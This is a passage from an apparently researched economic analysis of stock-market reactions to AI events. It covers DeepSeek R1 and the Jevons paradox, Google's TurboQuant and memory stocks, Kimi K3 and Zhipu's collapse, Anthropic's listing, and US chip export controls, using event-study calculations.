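| 2 times | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| 27 times | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.93 | 5.20 |

The two right-hand columns show the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain had burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power.

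Applying the formula to chips requires two more assumptions. Chip prices must stay the same, so that spending on compute rises and falls with the number of chips. Developers must also pass the whole saving on to customers. If each task needs a tenth as many chips but developers only halve their prices, then with an elasticity of 1.2 customers buy 2.3 times as much and the industry needs 0.23 times as many chips as before. R1's open weights made it less likely that developers would keep part of the saving.

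The formula also gives the elasticity implied by the fall in Nvidia's share price. Suppose Nvidia's profits are proportional to spending on compute. If investors came to believe in a permanent tenfold saving, the 17% fall implies that 10^(e−1) equals 0.83, so the elasticity is 0.92 and investors expected people to use about 8.3 times as much AI. If they believed in only a twofold saving, the implied elasticity is 0.73. Investors seeing a 46% chance of a tenfold saving with an elasticity of 0.8, and otherwise no change, would also explain the fall. In each case, the crash is compatible with investors expecting R1 to increase AI use a good deal.

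But investors already expected AI to get cheaper. *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates a fall of almost 90% a year, so a tenfold saving is roughly a year of ordinary progress arriving early. An investor who knew the trend had less reason to be alarmed than one who compared $5.6 million with billions.

The same estimates give a rough idea of the elasticity. Yearly spending grew about 2.4 times while the cost per unit of work fell about ninefold. If the lower cost had caused all of the growth, the elasticity would be about 1.4. But models also improved and many companies were trying AI for the first time, so the lower cost can't have caused all of the growth, and the true figure might be below 1. Chip sales kept growing after R1, but it is also unclear how much of that growth came from lower costs.

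### The arguments that week

Investors who sold were mainly worried about capital expenditure. David Morrison of the trading firm Trade Nation told the news agency AFP that cheap Chinese models had forced investors to reconsider company valuations and the outlook for that spending. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, described the same fear about the billions that large technology companies planned to spend. But he left his valuations of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet unchanged, and expected cheaper models to help all three in the long run.

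On the other side, Kahn argued that the Jevons paradox would apply. He said many large organisations had held back from AI because it cost too much to run for the benefit it brought, and at DeepSeek's prices they could afford many more uses. On social media, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also invoked Jevons. Both men were in effect claiming that the elasticity was above 1, without having a measurement of it. Microsoft rents out compute, so it would benefit if investors believed the claim.

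Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made an argument that doesn't depend on customers. He said there were many ways to turn compute into better performance. A developer that learns to train today's model for a tenth of the cost can spend the same budget on a much stronger one, and will probably have to if its competitors do. The argument holds as long as extra compute keeps improving models enough to be worth buying.

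Morningstar's Brian Colello kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. When customers are waiting for chips, a fall in demand shortens the queue before it reduces sales. This is a good reason to expect strong sales for the next year or two, but it is a weaker argument against the 17% fall in the share price, which must mostly reflect expectations about later profits, when the queue might be gone.

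Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush doubted that any large American company would build on DeepSeek's model. His view is relevant to whether OpenAI would lose customers, but hardly to demand for chips. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American developers could adopt them and need fewer chips per task without using its model.

### Google's TurboQuant and memory chips

Fourteen months later, investors had a similar scare about memory. On Tuesday 24 March 2026, Google Research published a blog post about a compression method called TurboQuant. When a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in a "key-value cache" to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with the length of the text and can fill much of the fast memory beside the processor.

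TurboQuant stores the numbers in this cache less precisely. It first applies a random rotation, which makes the values easier to round, and then uses one extra bit per number to correct the bias that rounding introduces. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) reported in *TurboQuant* that the method reduced the cache to 3 bits per number and shrank it at least sixfold, with no loss of accuracy in tests on fairly small open models. One step of the calculation ran up to eight times faster than with uncompressed 32-bit numbers.

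Reports again became less accurate as the news spread. Jo (2026), in *Google’s TurboQuant jolts memory stocks, but demand outlook seen intact*, described the method as up to eight times faster than Nvidia's H100, but the H100 was the processor on which Google had run its tests. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, called it Google's "DeepSeek moment". Few reports emphasized that the research paper, *TurboQuant* (2025), had been public since the previous April.

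Over Wednesday and Thursday, Micron fell about 10% and the storage company Sandisk about 14%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Will Google's TurboQuant compress chip demand or accelerate AI prevalence?* (2026). Most of that came on Thursday, two days after the announcement. The Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026) and Jo give the closing moves for that day:

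| 26 March 2026 | Main product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Flash storage | −11.0% |
| Western Digital | Hard disks | −7.7% |
| AMD | Processors | −7.5% |
| Micron | Memory | −7.0% |
| Intel | Processors | −6.5% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | −6.2% |
| TSMC | Manufactures processors | −6.2% |
| Samsung | Memory and electronics | −4.7% |
| Nvidia | AI processors | −4.2% |

This pattern reveals much less than the one in January 2025. If investors had been worried specifically about the memory that holds the cache, Micron and SK Hynix should have fallen much more than the rest. Instead AMD fell more than either of them, and so did a maker of hard disks, which have little to do with the cache. The S&P 500 also fell 1.7% that day as President Trump increased his threats against Iran. *Diminished Hopes for End of War, TurboQuant Impact*, a Korean market report, attributed further falls in Samsung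 and SK Hynix early on Friday to both the Iran news and TurboQuant. The two stocks recovered most of those losses by the close.

TurboQuant probably contributed to these losses. Thursday's trading in Seoul ended before New York opened, so SK Hynix fell before the American sell-off. But it is unclear how much of the losses TurboQuant caused.

Most of the Korean analysts quoted in the newspapers thought investors had overreacted, and several repeated the Jevons argument. Korea JoongAng Daily explained that if memory use per task fell to a sixth, total demand for memory could still rise as long as AI use grew more than sixfold. That threshold is too high, because the memory holds the model's parameters as well as the cache. If the cache fills 40% of the memory, shrinking it to a sixth of its size cuts total memory use by a third, and a 50% rise in AI use would make up for it.

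A 50% rise in use might still be hard to achieve, because memory is only one of the costs of running a model. If memory accounts for 30% of the cost and each task needs a third less of it, the task becomes only 10% cheaper. For a 10% lower price to raise use by 50%, the elasticity would have to be about 3.8 (ln 1.5 / ln(1/0.9)). The Jevons argument is therefore weaker for a memory maker than it was for Nvidia, since DeepSeek's methods seemed likely to make the whole task cheaper.

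However, full memory often limits how many requests a processor can serve. If the freed space let each processor serve 50% more requests, the whole task would become a third cheaper and the break-even elasticity would return to 1.

Later tests by engineers at the software company Red Hat give limited support to that hope. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques) tested the method on four larger models. The 3-bit versions scored up to 20 points lower on hard mathematics and coding problems. Every version processed 20 to 34% fewer tokens per second, because the processor had to unpack the compressed numbers before using them. But when many requests filled the memory, the method cut the longest waits for a first word from about 17 seconds to less than 3.5.

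An older method that stores the cache in 8-bit numbers already doubled its capacity, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed. The most practical version of TurboQuant, which uses 4 bits, increased capacity to as much as 3.4 times the original. An operator already using 8-bit numbers would therefore get up to about 1.7 times as much capacity by switching, well short of the sixfold saving in the headlines.

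## What did Kimi K3 show about competition among AI developers?

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Unlike DeepSeek R1, it was only moderately cheaper to use than its closest competitors. Investors could therefore react to a new competitor without having to rethink how many chips AI would need.

### A strong model at ordinary prices

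K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the research firm Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. K3 ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of long office projects, only Fable 5 did better.

Taboga compares the prices of several models with what it cost to run the whole index on each:

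| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Cost of the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | 58 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $6.00 | 52 | $640 |

Moonshot charged half as much per output token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the index on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 works through problems at length and produced about 130 million tokens in the tests, twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest of the six, taking more than twice as long as Sol to answer.

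### Which shares fell this time

Taboga measures the reaction to K3 from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July, without adjusting for the market, and sets it beside the reaction to R1:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
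| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but in July 2026 the largest losses were among Chinese developers rather than companies that supply compute. If Nvidia's beta was 2, as in the earlier illustration, the market's fall accounts for 3.0 of the 4.6 points that Nvidia lost. The remaining 1.6 points are less than half a standard deviation for a two-day window, compared with 5.6 standard deviations in January 2025. Nvidia's fall is therefore no clear evidence that K3 changed expectations about demand for chips. Shares in the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% on Monday 20 July. According to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), investors expected developers to spend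 more on infrastructure as they competed harder.

Taboga concludes that R1 was news about how much compute AI needs, whereas K3 was news that another credible supplier had entered the market at the existing price. The reaction of Meta's shares is partly consistent with this, because K3 did not offer the savings that Meta could have hoped for from R1.

The explanation needs adjusting for Zhipu, because K3 did not undercut it. Zhipu's models sold for far less than K3, and running the index on its GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much. But GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until then, and 吕 (2026) reported in *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解* that Zhipu had raised its prices several times on the strength of that lead. Further increases would be harder with a better open model about to appear. Investors did not wait to try that model. According to RYT9's *หุ้น Zhipu AI ดิ่ง 23%*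 (2026), Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and Zhipu's shares collapsed ten days before that date.

### What a company needs besides a model

Zhipu lost a third of its value, while Tencent, which also develops open-weight models, lost about 1%. Taboga attributes the difference to Tencent's "complementary assets", the things a company needs besides a model to make money from AI.

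Customers mostly buy a service, which combines the model with software that gives it instructions and checks its work, connections to search engines and company databases, and data centres that can serve millions of people quickly. Publishing a model's weights gives away only the model. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked serving capacity. A company like Tencent already has data centres and can put a new model into products that people use every day.

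Customers also find it hard to switch because they have saved conversations, set up access permissions and built internal tests around one developer's models. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need to know where their data goes and whom they can hold liable, and a downloaded model file doesn't provide that information. Many would also hesitate to use a Chinese provider, since Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence.

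Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025 as evidence that such things are worth money. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. Switching is easy on OpenRouter, so something must have justified the higher price. It may have been the better performance, though, which can be worth a great deal when mistakes are expensive. By July 2026, however, the closed models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, and one startup, Lindy, had reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

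User data might also protect developers, unless competitors can extract it through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to send Claude about 3.4 million queries, many of them about skills at which K3 later did well. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on such answers.

Taboga doubts that copying works well for long tasks. If a copied model has a probability ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the probability that it does so at least once in T steps is:

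1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a model trained to copy another has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, its chance of making at least one is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. The copy has seen only situations that the original reached, so it hasn't learned how to recover from its own mistakes. But K3 came second in a test of long projects, so either Moonshot relied little on copying or copying works better than this argument suggests.

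### Protected or merely diversified?

The small falls at Tencent and Alibaba are weaker evidence than they seem that complementary assets protect a company. If AI models made up 3% of Tencent's value and K3 wiped out 35% of that, Tencent's shares would have fallen by about 1%, which is close to what happened. Investors could therefore have thought Tencent's model business was as vulnerable as Zhipu's. The returns alone don't let us distinguish a company protected by its complementary assets from one that simply has many other businesses.

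Alphabet and Meta pose a different problem for the argument. Few companies have more users, data or computing capacity, yet both fell further than Nvidia. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic explains very little of its loss. If Alphabet was worth $4 trillion, its 6.5% fall cost shareholders $260 billion. Futures contracts tied to Anthropic fell 1.8% over the same days, which would be a loss of only $17 billion for all of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion.

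Neither Alphabet nor Meta provides a good test of how much complementary assets protect a company, because the earnings season, the chip sell-off and the war news fell in the same window. About half of Alphabet's fall matched the fall in the Nasdaq 100. If Alphabet's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the other 3.4 points are 1.6 standard deviations over two days, which is not significant. Meta's fall exceeded the index's by even less. Investors may still have thought that K3 threatened Google's models or its search business, in which case complementary assets protect less than Taboga supposes.

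That news can hardly explain why Zhipu's shares fell by a third and Tencent's by 1%, because a war or a chip sell-off should not affect two Chinese AI developers so differently. News about Zhipu itself, which is not on Taboga's list, is a greater problem for interpreting its fall.

### Zhipu's other problems

Moonshot released K3 early on 17 July, Beijing time, after Hong Kong trading had closed on the 16th. That day Zhipu fell 28.5% and MiniMax 15.6%, according to 新浪科技's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Zhipu lost 35.1% over Taboga's window, so it must already have fallen about 9% on 16 July. Rumours about K3 could have caused that fall, but falls of that size were common. Both companies were down more than 10% during trading on 26 June, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫 智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026). If Zhipu's daily returns have a standard deviation of 7%, the fall on 16 July was unremarkable,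 but the fall on 17 July was about four standard deviations.

Zhipu fell another 19.6% on Monday 20 July, after the period Taboga studied. 虎嗅网's *智谱AI两个交易日跌超3000亿港元，Kimi K3发布打破估值逻辑* (2026) argues that K3 was only the trigger and that investors were reconsidering an inflated price. Even after both falls, Zhipu was worth about 53 times its annual recurring revenue (a year's income at the current rate of subscriptions and contracts), compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 16 for Anthropic. Zhipu's ratio appears to depend on an unconfirmed report that its recurring revenue had reached $1 billion. It would be above 200 if based on the $250 million a year that its main platform was bringing in at the end of March.

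Zhipu's share price was high partly because investors could buy almost no other specialised AI developer except MiniMax. In July, restrictions on selling expired for some existing shareholders of both companies, and Zhipu issued HK$31 billion of new shares. Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to list. If new listings shrink the premium on existing AI shares, as Chen's insurance model predicts, part of the fall in Zhipu's share price may reflect competition for investors' money rather than for customers.

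The size of Zhipu's loss also suggests that K3 did more than move profits from one developer to another. Zhipu lost about $39 billion in market value over the two days. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a listing that would value the company at about $30 billion. If that valuation is roughly right, Moonshot must have gained less from K3 than Zhipu lost. Investors either expected customers to get much of the difference through lower prices, or had decided that Zhipu had been overvalued.

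Zhipu's shares kept falling after new models were released, including its own. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and a few days later its shares fell nearly 17% in a morning. Investors had hoped for a larger flagship model, according to 吕, and were also nervous about forthcoming results. *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reported that both Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply in October when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. By then investors had plenty of other investments in AI developers to look forward to, but a second fall after a Moonshot release makes it less likely that the first was a coincidence.

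### Futures on private developers

Over Taboga's window, the cryptocurrency futures tied to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8%, far less than the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax. This fits the idea that strong products and established customers protect the American developers. But OpenAI had the largest base of consumer subscribers, so by that logic its futures should have fallen less than Anthropic's.

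Such small differences probably mean little. In a market this thin, one large order can move the price, and the traders may be quite different from people who buy shares. If a contract is mispriced, other traders can't easily correct the price by buying or selling the private company's shares.

Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, gave a much larger estimate of the loss, saying K3 had removed $314 billion from IG's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Applying the falls in the futures to the companies' valuations at their latest funding rounds gives a loss of only about $60 billion. The two estimates may cover slightly different days, but the fivefold gap shows how little anyone knew about what investors thought the companies were worth.

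### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, investors could compare a large American pure-play developer with its chip suppliers. *Anthropic首秀“高开低走”，港美AI股承压，OpenAI面临新定价* (吕, 2026) reported that the shares sold for $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The next day MiniMax fell 10.8% and Zhipu 7.2%. These falls are consistent with Chen's scarcity argument, but the wider market was also falling. American indices had dropped about 2% overnight, and Hong Kong's technology index was down more than 4% at one point.

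There is still no evidence of how Anthropic's shares respond to a new flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic had no listed shares when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*) or when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*).

The closest thing to a test came on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia led a rally in AI shares that day, while Anthropic fell about 1.4% to $87.64. The analyst Patrick Moorhead said he would sell his Anthropic shares because Huang would push open-weight models harder (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Nvidia can gain from free models because customers need chips to run them, but Anthropic has to compete with them. News about demand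 for compute should have moved both shares in the same direction, so their opposite moves fit Moorhead's explanation.

Three days earlier, on 20 November, the chipmakers had instead fallen more than Anthropic. *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) reported that Anthropic lost 8.5%, while Nvidia lost about 14% and AMD about 13%. Investors seemed more worried about chipmakers than about Anthropic, although Nvidia also faced a reported accounting investigation.

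Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), amid speculation that the company would announce a way to break a new form of encryption. On 3 December they rose another 8.3% to $121.04. International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had reportedly barely grown since September, partly because GPT-6.2 had disappointed customers. A competitor's disappointing release should help Anthropic for the same reason that K3's success hurt Zhipu. But Anthropic was also about to join the Nasdaq-100, so funds that track the index would have to buy its shares.

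Anthropic's daily returns in these two weeks had a standard deviation of roughly 8%. With that much volatility, a new model would have to move the shares by about 16%, or some $300 billion, before the usual test could detect the effect. Analysts also can't yet estimate how the shares normally move with the market, because the 120 trading days that MacKinlay uses for this estimate won't have passed until May 2027.

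## What do reactions to export controls reveal?

Export controls can suddenly cut a chipmaker's sales, even when customers want as many chips as before. The chipmaker's market value should then fall by the profit investors expect it to lose, and share price gains in the buyer's country may show which companies investors expect to replace it.

### Lists of banned customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps several lists of foreign organisations to which American companies may not sell certain goods without a licence. It usually refuses licences for sales to organisations on the main list, the Entity List. Economists find these lists useful because each addition has a date, and databases of supply relationships show which American companies were selling to the newly listed customer.

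*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the largest study, covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022 and 156 American suppliers. (A revised version is titled *Securing Technological Leadership?*) The economists estimated each supplier's normal returns from 150 to 50 trading days before the announcement, then added up its abnormal returns from 10 days before to 20 days after. The suppliers lost 2.5% on average. Most of the loss came between the day before the announcement and two days after it, when the cumulative abnormal return fell from a statistically insignificant −0.6% to −2.7% (95% confidence interval −3.8% to −1.5%).

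For the average supplier this meant a loss of $857 million. Crosignani and colleagues multiply this loss by 156 suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. The total counts each supplier once, although some had customers banned several times. Multiplying by all 250 events would give $214 billion. *Collateral Damage*, from the think tank CSIS, mistakenly attributes the 2.5% and the $130 billion to the chip rules of October 2022 alone, when both figures summarise 13 years of bans.

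Two other studies found losses of nearly the same size. *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?* (Allen, 2021) put the loss at 2.2%. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary paper that uses only the Entity List, found a loss of 2.7% from five days before the news to five days after. The studies draw on many of the same bans, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Liu and colleagues' data, the number of affected suppliers jumps in May 2019, when BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the list.

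President Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods that month, so chip exporters' shares might have fallen anyway. Crosignani and colleagues respond that the tariffs did not single out particular companies, and that they compare suppliers with exporters of similar size in the same industry. But they make that comparison only for revenue and jobs in later years. For share prices they use a factor model, which does not remove the effect of news about one industry's trade with China. Allen finds that shares of suppliers with stronger ties to the banned customers fell more, which is better evidence because a general tariff scare would not easily explain it.

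The 2.5% fall in the suppliers' share prices makes sense if investors expected profits to recover within a few years. Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers' operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level after the controls. A permanent loss of that size should have cut share prices by a quarter. But a quarter of profit lost for three years, the period the study follows, adds up to three quarters of one year's profit, or 3% of the value of a company worth 25 times its yearly profit. The suppliers also did not cut their capital expenditure. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the same economists take this as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profits more than long-term opportunities.

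None of this transfers directly to AI chips. Most of the banned customers were in telecoms, transport and electronic equipment, and each ban took away only one buyer, whereas a rule on AI chips stops sales of a product to an entire country.

### Why Chinese suppliers gained

Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese companies that sold to the banned customers, identifying these suppliers mainly from companies' lists of their five largest suppliers and customers. Over the same 11 days, the suppliers' shares had an abnormal return of 3.48%. The gain remains statistically significant after Kolari and Pynnönen's correction for shares that move together.

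A ban should damage the Chinese customer and reduce what it buys from everyone. The rise in its Chinese suppliers' shares therefore suggests that investors expected it to replace enough American parts with Chinese ones to more than offset that reduction. Suppose the customer spends $100 million a year on parts, $60 million of it in China and $40 million in America. If the ban shrinks its total purchases by 20% and it buys everything that remains in China, its Chinese suppliers sell $80 million instead of $60 million. If its purchases shrink by more than 40%, they sell less than before, even without American competition. Some investors may also have expected government support for Chinese suppliers, which Liu and colleagues mention as a possibility.

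Supply records support the same conclusion. Crosignani and colleagues found that banned Chinese companies dropped American suppliers and took on Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers outside America also sold more. For example, the Dutch company ASML sold more of its machines to Chinese chipmakers for several years, until the Dutch government restricted those sales.

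But a new supplier with a protected market can be a good investment even if its parts are worse than the old supplier's. In Liu and colleagues' data, the Chinese suppliers' return on assets rose by only about 0.4 percentage points after the bans, and their patenting seems to have declined, perhaps because they no longer had to compete with leading foreign companies.

The first broad chip rules had the opposite effect on Chinese shares. On Friday 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. When trading resumed on Monday, an index of Chinese semiconductor companies fell nearly 6%, according to DW's *Chinese semiconductor shares tumble after US export controls* (2022). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported falls of up to 20% among Chinese and Taiwanese companies, including the equipment makers Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication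 Equipment. Caixin's *Chinese Semiconductor Stocks Nosedive as U.S. Tightens Chip Export Controls* (2022) reported that investors feared Chinese chipmakers and designers would lose access to key components. Investors evidently expected this to outweigh the benefit of any customers that Chinese companies gained from Nvidia.

American chip shares fell too. CSIS reports that the main semiconductor index fell 8% after the October 2022 rules and 3% after the October 2023 update, and that it later recovered. The 8% drop is an unreliable measure of the reaction to the rules, because AMD had warned of weak sales the evening before they came out.

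### Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay just within US export limits. It was slower at training than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere but competitive at running finished models, and Chinese orders had been growing since DeepSeek's success, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would apply indefinitely. After the market closed on Tuesday 15 April, Nvidia told investors about the requirement and said it would take a $5.5 billion charge. Its shares fell about 6% in after-hours trading and closed nearly 7% lower on Wednesday.

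News Quantified reported that Nvidia was worth just under $2.5 trillion by Thursday evening, after losing more than $250 billion in two days. That implies a value of about $2.75 trillion on Tuesday, so Wednesday's fall cost shareholders about $190 billion. This is roughly 35 times the charge, but the ratio is misleading because the charge covers only H20 inventory and orders Nvidia had already placed with its suppliers, not the sales it would have made later.

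Analysts had estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion worth of H20s to China in 2024, according to Lim (2025), in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*, so the fall equals about 16 years of sales at that level. For the lost revenue in the current year, JPMorgan's Harlan Sur estimated $15 to $16 billion and Jefferies' Blayne Curtis $10 billion. With the earlier assumptions of 55 cents of profit per dollar of sales and a value of 25 times yearly profit, these estimates imply the following losses:

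| Lost yearly sales | Lost yearly profit | Value if lost forever | Share of Nvidia's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (Jefferies) | $5.5 billion | $138 billion | 5.0% |
| $12 billion (2024 shipments) | $6.6 billion | $165 billion | 6.0% |
| $15.5 billion (JPMorgan) | $8.5 billion | $213 billion | 7.8% |

The permanent loss of the H20 business would therefore explain the whole fall. Investors need not have feared anything worse.

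Tariffs make it harder to isolate the effect of the H20 news. The S&P 500 fell about 2.2% that Wednesday, and ASML warned the same week that trade tensions were making its outlook less certain, as Quartz reported. If Nvidia's beta is 2, as assumed earlier, the market's decline accounts for 4.4 points of Nvidia's fall. The remaining 2.5 points or so are one standard deviation, which is not statistically significant. On this evidence alone, an analyst could not say that the H20 news had any effect.

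Nvidia's shares fell about 6% on Tuesday evening, within hours of its announcement and before Wednesday's market fall, which suggests that the news caused at least part of the drop. AMD, whose MI308 chip needed a licence under the same rule, fell about 7% that evening. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the news reduced Nvidia's market value by 2.5 to 6%, or about $70 to $165 billion.

The lower half of that range is less than the table predicts, possibly for ordinary reasons. Jefferies wrote that it had expected the ban, though not its size, and if investors had already put the chance of a ban at 50%, only half of the loss remained to appear in the price. Nvidia also had customers waiting elsewhere, so it could use some of the same factory capacity to make other chips. Fear of further rules could have added to the fall while these two factors reduced it, so the price is consistent with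 such a fear but isn't evidence for it.

### Did investors learn to expect reversals?

In mid-July 2025, three months after the "indefinite" restriction, Nvidia said that the government would grant licences for the H20. Its shares rose 4% the next day. The rise was smaller in percentage terms than the 7% fall in April, but Nvidia had since grown to about $4 trillion, so it was worth about $160 billion. In dollars, investors valued the return of the Chinese market about as highly as they had valued its loss.

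They should not have done so if they expected the policy to keep changing. Let π be the yearly profit from Chinese sales, and suppose that the chance of a reversal in any year is λ, whether the government currently allows the sales or forbids them. Let D be the difference between Nvidia's value when sales are legal and when they are not. With legal sales, Nvidia earns π but may lose D. Without them, it earns nothing but may regain D. Subtracting one case from the other gives, approximately:

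(r − g) × D = π − 2λD, so D = π/(r − g + 2λ)

For a yearly profit of $6.6 billion, r − g of 4% and Nvidia's value in April 2025, this gives:

| Yearly chance of a reversal | Effect of each change | Share of Nvidia's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $165 billion | 6.0% |
| 5% | $47 billion | 1.7% |
| 10% | $28 billion | 1.0% |
| 25% | $12 billion | 0.4% |

Even a modest chance of reversal should make reactions small. The moves in April and July 2025 were both large, so investors seem to have treated each decision as close to permanent. (The profit at stake in July may have been larger than $6.6 billion, which would leave room for some doubt, but not for a reversal every few months.)

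Later reactions were weaker. In August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, both companies' shares moved by less than 1%. This doesn't necessarily mean investors had learned anything. On $12 billion of annual sales, the payment would be $1.8 billion a year, and even a permanent cost of that size would be worth only about 1% of Nvidia's market value at the time.

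On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's shares rose almost 2% that day as reports of the decision circulated and about 2% more after the close, but they ended the following day slightly lower. The response was muted compared with July, when news about the weaker H20 added $160 billion to Nvidia's market value. Investors may have learned that permission could disappear again. They also had reason to doubt that Chinese companies would buy the H200, because the Chinese government had been discouraging purchases of the H20.

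China's smaller share of Nvidia's revenue could also have weakened the reactions. Customers with billing addresses in China provided 17% of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year and 13% in the next, according to Lim. The decline in the reactions is only weak evidence that investors had come to expect reversals, because there were only a handful of events, and each concerned a different chip on different terms.

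### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre abroad. On 16 November, BIS issued a rule against this. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the rule requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries to identify who is using their chips. It also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access.

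Technology shares across Asia fell on 17 November, and one Nvidia partner lost nearly 10%, according to International Business Times' *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (2026). One would expect this pattern if the losses fell on companies that build and run data centres for Chinese tenants.

Nvidia's own reaction to the export controls is almost impossible to isolate. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. On 13 November, with new rules already in draft, Nvidia closed 4.3% lower while other chip shares held their gains, according to The Culled Criterion's *Nvidia's 4.34% Slide Exposes the Remote-Access Export Choke Point* (2026), an article by a partly automated news site. If investors had been reacting mainly to the draft rules, AMD and others should have fallen too, so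 Huang's departure is the more likely cause. The rule took effect on 19 November, but its contents had been public since Monday. An event study covering 19 November and the following day would attribute to the rule Nvidia's 14% fall amid the reported accounting investigation.

The true effect on Nvidia was probably modest, given the amounts at stake. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that by 5 December the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Even if all of that had been one year's purchases of Nvidia chips, it would be only about 3% of the $391 billion in sales that analysts expected for the financial year. Other customers will also rent some of those chips.

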